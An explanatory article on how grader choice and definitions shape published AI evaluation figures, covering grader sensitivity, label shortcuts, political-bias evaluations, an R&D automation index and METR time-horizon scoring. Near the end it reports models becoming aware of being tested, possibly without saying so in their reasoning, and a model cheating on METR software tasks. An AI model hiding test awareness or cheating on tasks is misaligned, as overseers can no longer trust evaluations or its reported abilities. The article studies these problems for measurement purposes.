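| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| New formatting | No | 2.9% |
| More or less formal wording | No | 5.3% |
| Different order of clauses | No | 8.4% |
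| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Removal of a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Added emphasis | Yes | 23.5% |
| Removal of a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |

Average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319, so the graders missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. The cut-offs guaranteed the high invariance, so the finding is the low sensitivity at that level of invariance. All seven graders detected changes in scope more often than changes in strength. Both kinds were about equally clear to the people who labelled the edits, who agreed on roughly nine judgments in ten for each.

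Repeatability was a poor guide to sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive grader (0.561), but its repeated grades agreed with each other least often (0.41). Llama 4 Scout's repeated grades agreed much more often (0.97), but it responded to only 9% of the property-changing edits. More repeatable graders weren't always less sensitive, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite repeated its grades perfectly and had the third-highest sensitivity.

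The study is a preprint, and its abstract mentions a result about prompting for accuracy that, according to the main text, the study did not measure. The seven graders were mostly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better. A grader may detect a change without moving its score past the cut-off, in which case low sensitivity overstates how much it missed.

Graders A and B would both notice an outright lie inserted into an innocent transcript, but they disagree about omissions. If the team tests them by deleting the assistant's sentence about the cancellation fee, it can't say whether the verdict should change until it has decided whether an omission counts as deception. Once it has a definition, the team can use such edits to check whether a grader follows it.

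### Labels that don't require reading the answer

Agreement with human labels is weak evidence if a grader can reach it without considering the property. Chen and colleagues tested this by training simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. The predictors had no access to what the answers meant. Given both answers in a pair, they chose the one that the label favours in these shares of cases:

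| Label set | Correct choices from surface features |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

The highest raw agreement with people on MT-Bench in the 21-grader audit was 85%. That is 35 points above the 50% expected from guessing, but only about 18 points above a predictor that can't understand either answer. The comparison with the predictor is rough because the two studies did not use exactly the same pairs.

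These results don't show that the labels are wrong, because people may prefer longer answers, or better answers may tend to be longer. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate these two explanations for MT-Bench. If people do prefer longer answers, a benchmark meant to predict their preferences could reasonably reward length, but one meant to measure accuracy could not.

The finding is compatible with the audit by Norman and colleagues, where every grader had a verbosity bias below 0.011. The labels used to check a grader can be predictable from surface features even when length doesn't affect the grader's scores, so low verbosity bias doesn't make the labels a better test.

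Removing such clues is difficult. RewardBench limits the length of the preferred answers so that graders can't succeed by choosing the longer one. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right in 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench, where scores were closest to guessing, presents every pair in several styles.

The worst set in the study took its labels from how a program had produced each text, and surface features predicted 99.6% of those labels. A deception benchmark could easily have the same fault. If a team creates deceptive transcripts with one prompt and honest ones with another, a grader might tell them apart by style and score almost perfectly without detecting any deception.

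Teams without labels sometimes compare graders with each other. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, two locally run graders agreed with two commercial ones about as well as the commercial ones agreed with each other. The comparison also showed that one commercial grader flagged invented facts where no other grader found any. Such comparisons can therefore reveal a faulty grader, but DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that graders can agree because they share a bias. No dental hygiene expert had yet graded the responses.

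### Two standards for a faithful interpretation

A grader's scores and people's ratings can also measure different properties under the same name. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five language models write one sentence on what the speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded all the sentences. Four trained people rated a sample of 60, with three of them rating each sentence.

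In one excerpt, the interviewer exclaimed that something was "a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. The human raters gave this an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the grader gave it 2 out of 5 for faithfulness because the excerpt didn't explicitly mention astonishment. In another, the interviewer said little more than "for math teacher", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing long experience as an educator. The human raters gave that 2.22, and the grader gave it 5. The human raters judged whether the sentence captured what the speaker meant, while the grader compared it with the literal words and the topic.

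Some of this disagreement came from the study's design. The grader used ready-made criteria from Amazon's evaluation service, such as "faithfulness" and "correctness", while the people used a separate rubric for interpretive accuracy, nuance and coherence. The study therefore can't show how well the grader would have done with the people's rubric, but it does show that a grader can disagree with people when a team picks a ready-made criterion because its name sounds right.

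The grader gave the top coherence mark to any sentence without a contradiction, and 59 of the 60 sentences received it. If Han and colleagues repeated the grading, these scores would look extremely stable, but they could hardly distinguish one sentence from another. Yet when the team averaged the scores for each of the five models, coherence had the highest positive correlation with people's overall ratings, at 0.67. With only five models, a correlation that large could easily arise by chance.

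The human ratings show how averaging can hide disagreement. The reliability of one person's ratings was only 0.49 to 0.55, depending on the criterion. For the average of three people it was 0.74 to 0.78, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. This higher reliability doesn't show whether the three people disagreed because they were careless or because they understood "nuance" differently.

The grader and the people agreed on which two of the five models were worst, though not on their order. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using graders to eliminate weak models and people to compare the rest. This is a sensible way to use a grader whose standard differs from people's, as long as the weak models fail by both standards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two worst models, often stopped mid-sentence.

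### What low agreement can mean

Suppose that a team finds a kappa of 0.33 between two people who label transcripts for deception. The team might conclude that it needs better raters. It might instead need a better rubric, or the property itself may be unsettled. The agreement figure is the same in all three situations, so the team has to collect more data:

| Possible cause | Extra data | Result that would support it |
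|---|---|---|
| Careless raters | The same people label the same transcripts again after a few weeks | They often contradict their own earlier labels |
| Missing facts | The raters see the contract or other documents and label again | Most disagreements disappear |
| A poor rubric | Raters explain their labels, and the team rewrites unclear instructions | People who disagreed accept the same clarification |
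| An unsettled property | Several people write definitions independently, and raters say which labels they find reasonable | Careful people defend different definitions, or find both labels reasonable |

The benchmark for the first test is the rate at which the two people disagree with each other. In the example at the start of this section, they disagreed on 12 of 100 transcripts. If random slips caused all the disagreement, and both people were equally careless, each would also contradict themselves on about 12 transcripts when they labelled the set again. If each contradicts themselves on only one or two, they are applying stable but different standards.

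When a new rule raises agreement between raters, it may have cleared up a misunderstanding or settled a dispute in one side's favor. Kappa could rise equally in both cases, so higher agreement doesn't prove that a poor rubric caused the earlier disagreement. Only the raters' reasons can show which of the two happened.

Chen and colleagues found two of these causes in one set of edits, which were meant to make sentences longer without changing their claims. The people who checked the edits agreed too rarely. One cause was that the model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim that the evidence doesn't support. By majority vote, the checkers judged that 67% of the first batch of 46 edits had changed the claim. Rewriting the instructions three times didn't solve the problem, so the researchers added a program that rejected such phrases, and the share fell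 to 11%.

Agreement barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.57. One of the three people now thought that 32 of the 46 edits changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. That person had agreed well with the others on the rest of the study, so carelessness was unlikely. The remaining edits added a more precise description of something already in the sentence, and the instructions didn't cover whether that changes the claim. Chen and colleagues excluded these edits and reported the question as unsettled. A majority vote would have given these edits labels that looked as firm as the others.

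## How far the chosen definition moves published rates

Chen and colleagues could leave their disputed edits out of the results. A company that publishes a rate usually has to include every item, so its definition determines how the borderline ones are counted. The choice of definition can reverse a ranking if the systems have different shares of borderline items, as with systems X and Y, and can alter a trend if one system's share changes over time.

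### Two evaluations of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic published evaluations of political bias five weeks apart in autumn 2025. Each company used one of its own models as the main grader.

The evaluation in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores single replies. It contains about 500 questions on 100 topics, and each topic has five versions that range from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is very biased, after checking for five faults:

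- The reply dismisses the user's political viewpoint.
- It amplifies the political stance in the question.
- It presents political opinions as the model's own.
- It favours one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user didn't ask for a one-sided answer.
- It declines a political question without a valid reason.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's replies to 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of replies for what Anthropic calls even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also checks whether replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses.

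The same system can do well under one definition and badly under the other. An assistant that enthusiastically agrees with whoever is asking would do badly on OpenAI's evaluation, because it amplifies the user's stance and presents opinions as its own. But it could get a perfect score for even-handedness if it is equally enthusiastic and thorough for both sides. Another assistant might write three detailed paragraphs for one party's policy and a few bullet points for the other's. Anthropic's grader would mark the pair down, but a grader that read each response alone might find nothing wrong with either, since both users asked for one side of the argument.

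The two evaluations therefore measure different properties, and no formula converts one rate into the other. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models, while Anthropic ranked GPT-5 fifth of six systems for even-handedness, at 89%. Both results can be correct. Anthropic also ran GPT-5 with little reasoning and no system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), so the two companies tested slightly different systems.

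Other definitions would move the results further. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), a US executive order requires chatbots to be free of political bias if their makers do business with the government, but its definition points towards supporting the government's own position on contentious issues. A reply that treats both sides of such an issue equally would score well on Anthropic's evaluation and could still be biased under the order. Harrison (2025) describes a study, co-written by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant when popular models discussed contentious topics. If bias is defined as the slant users perceive, a model becomes less biased when users see it as more neutral, regardless of how it scores on a rubric.

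### What the bias scores leave open

OpenAI used the same method to measure political bias on test questions and in a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, and the published figures look very different. On the test questions, its older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. In the real traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of replies showed any sign of political bias.

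The second figure is small partly because most people ask ChatGPT about other things, as OpenAI acknowledges. If one reply in a thousand answered a politically slanted question, a rate of 0.01% of all replies would be 10% of the replies to slanted questions. The 0.01% also depends on what score counts as "any sign of bias", which OpenAI doesn't state in its post. It can't be any score above zero, because even the reference replies that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

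OpenAI used those reference replies to check the grader while revising the instructions, but its post gives no figure for how closely the grader agreed with people or another model. Repeated grading would make each score steadier, but it wouldn't settle what "legitimate viewpoints" means, a term that Gur-Arieh and colleagues question.

The improvement from one generation to the next depends less on the definition than the scores do. Both GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4o and o3 on all five kinds of bias, so they would come out ahead however OpenAI weighted the five, as long as the same grader scored all the models. Only a new criterion or a different reading of the existing ones could reverse the order. The size of the improvement, about 30%, depends on the weights.

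Anthropic's criteria don't all rank systems in the same order. These are its results for four of the six systems:

| System | Even-handed pairs | Replies that acknowledge opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Grok 4 ranks first among these four on even-handedness and third on opposing views. Anthropic treats even-handedness as the primary measure and regards the small differences among the top systems as insignificant. A reader who thinks an unbiased assistant should mention counterarguments would put Opus 4.1 well ahead.

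Eleven days after the post appeared, Anthropic corrected Sonnet 4.5's figure in the middle column from 28% to 35%, which moved the model from last of these four to second. When systems are this close, an ordinary reporting error can affect their ranking as much as the choice of definition.

Anthropic acknowledges that the pass rate depends on its choice of rubric. Hardly any pair of replies would pass if the rubric required words such as "although" to appear in the same place in both, while a rubric that compared only length would miss a difference in persuasive language. Anthropic says it chose a standard between these two, and that very different measures of political bias might give quite different results.

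### Two graders with one rubric

Anthropic also compared its grader, Sonnet 4.5, with other models. It agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed. Human raters in a similar evaluation agreed with each other 85% of the time, and Anthropic concludes that the models were substantially more consistent than people.

These percentages include agreement by chance. The six systems' even-handedness scores average about 90%, and two graders who passed pairs at random at that rate would agree on 82% of them. Correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.56 for the models' 92% agreement and about 0.17 for the people's 85%. These are rough estimates, because the real kappas depend on how often each rater passed a pair. They suggest that the models agreed moderately and that people may have had very different ideas of what counts as even-handed.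 The models may have been more consistent only because they interpreted the word in the same way.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares GPT-5's grades with Claude's on a sample of 250 prompts. The graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some, one reply sounded neutral and helpful but never engaged with the request, for example by remarking only that the issue is complex. In others, one side got a better-organised argument with more evidence. Part of the gap may be technical, because Claude's scores came from the probabilities it assigned to its next word and GPT-5's came from its written answer, so Anthropic couldn't match their cut-offs exactly.

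Llama 4's 66% thus partly reflects Llama 4's behavior and partly Claude's stricter reading. More grading by either model would not remove the difference between the graders. Their even-handedness scores correlated at 0.86 across the tested systems, but as in the essay audit, that doesn't rule out a difference in severity.

Repeating the whole evaluation several times would help with a different problem by averaging out variation between runs. Each run generates new replies, and Anthropic warns that results may vary between runs by more than its confidence intervals indicate.

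### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 to AL5. These are its ends and the two levels that matter most for the figure:

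| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI has no part in the work |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises |
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously, from finding a problem to deploying the solution |

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. At least 64% of the work was therefore at AL3, just below the cutoff for the headline figure.

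That boundary is vague. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training job is slow, rejects one step of its plan and then lets it finish. Graders could disagree about whether this is close direction or supervision. If every task at AL3 moved up a level, Claude would lead more than 90% of the work. If a grader counted Claude as leading only when the human didn't interfere with the plan, the share might be much less than 26%.

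Anthropic's own models rated the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Repeating the ratings would remove slips in reading those records, but not errors caused by information missing from them. If the engineer rejected the step in an unrecorded conversation, the records would show a single high-level prompt followed by a finished job. To estimate such errors, the company could have the engineers who did the work rate a sample of it without seeing the model's ratings.

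Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The lack of a standard method matters most for comparisons between companies. Anthropic wants other laboratories to publish similar figures, but if each used its own model, records and definition of "leads", one laboratory might report the highest figure only because its grader classifies work as AI-led more readily.

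The boundary affects the trend as well. In a constructed example, AI's share of each task was spread evenly between 10% and 50% in February and between 30% and 70% in August:

| AI "leads" if it does more than | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the task | 0% | 25% |
| 40% of the task | 25% | 75% |

The underlying change is 20 points for the average task in both rows. Within six months, the rate of AI leadership rises from zero under the higher boundary and triples from an already common level under the lower one. The choice of boundary therefore changes the size of the trend and how sudden it looks, but not its direction. Using a different boundary at each date would be more serious, because that alone could create a rise. So could a new version of the rating model or a change in what staff write down.

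### Other measures of AI's part in research

Later figures from Anthropic and from outside point in the same direction but differ greatly in size because they measure different things. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic, in a filing for its stock-market launch, said Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. This is compatible with Claude leading a much lower share of the work, because an engineer can direct Claude closely while Claude writes every line.

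In November, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR published an assessment based on about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

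A share of work is only loosely tied to a gain in speed. If Claude led 26% of the work and did it instantly, while people did the other 74% one task after another at the old pace, the work would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the speed would require large gains in the rest of the work too. That fits METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. METR's estimate has weaknesses, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and the tasks behind the estimate are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement.

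*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking several measures together, including capital's share of AI research spending. Researchers can calculate that share from accounts without deciding whether a person directed or supervised a task. But it is further from what most people mean by AI leading research, since a laboratory could spend more on computers for many reasons.

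### Awareness of being tested

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the share of test conversations in which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. A language model labelled the conversations, and one counted if the trained model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers, showed that it took the situation for a test.

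Even within the written reasoning, a grader has to decide what counts as awareness. "This could be a test" might be enough, or the rubric might require the model to conclude that it is a test. A looser rule would raise the rate at both ends of the training run.

A model could also recognise a test without writing that it does, which is a harder problem. Suppose it recognised 25% of the tests throughout training, but mentioned this in 8% of those cases at the start and 82.4% at the end. The measured rate would rise from 2% to 20.6% with no change in what the model recognised. Training could even teach a model to recognise more tests but mention fewer of them, so the measured rate would fall while recognition rose. The choice between "recognises" and "writes that it recognises" could therefore reverse the trend, and regrading the same text could not show whether it had.

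The narrower property, measured by the written rate, is enough for a team that wants to know how often its monitors could catch a model reasoning about a test. To learn whether the model behaves well merely because it recognises tests, the team needs the broader property and would have to look for evidence in the model's behaviour, for instance by varying how realistic the same scenario is.

### Three scores for one model

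The choice of definition can affect a number just as much when the dispute has little to do with how a model grades text. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The set has more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

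METR detected cheating, meaning that the model improved its result by means the task didn't allow, more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate then depended on how to score those attempts:

| Detected cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
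| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

For example, suppose a model tries a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the team discards those attempts (two of the remaining five) and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rule puts the task within the model's 50% horizon.

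Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as instructed. It probably underestimates what the model could do if it had no way to cheat, because some of the attempts where it cheated might have succeeded honestly. Discarding those attempts would correct for this if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts are mostly on easier tasks and the estimate is too high. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means.

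More attempts would narrow the interval around 11.3 hours. They could help even more with the 71-hour estimate, whose interval is wide because discarding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. But even with unlimited attempts, the three rules would converge to three different horizons. Cheating that METR missed counts as success under all three rules, so detection is a separate source of error. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

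The rule can also change the ranking. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. A fair comparison under another rule would require rescoring the other models too, which might raise their horizons. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably gain more, though, because it cheated more often. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four doublings, so the choice of rule for this one model could make progress over time look ordinary or extremely fast.

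METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems.
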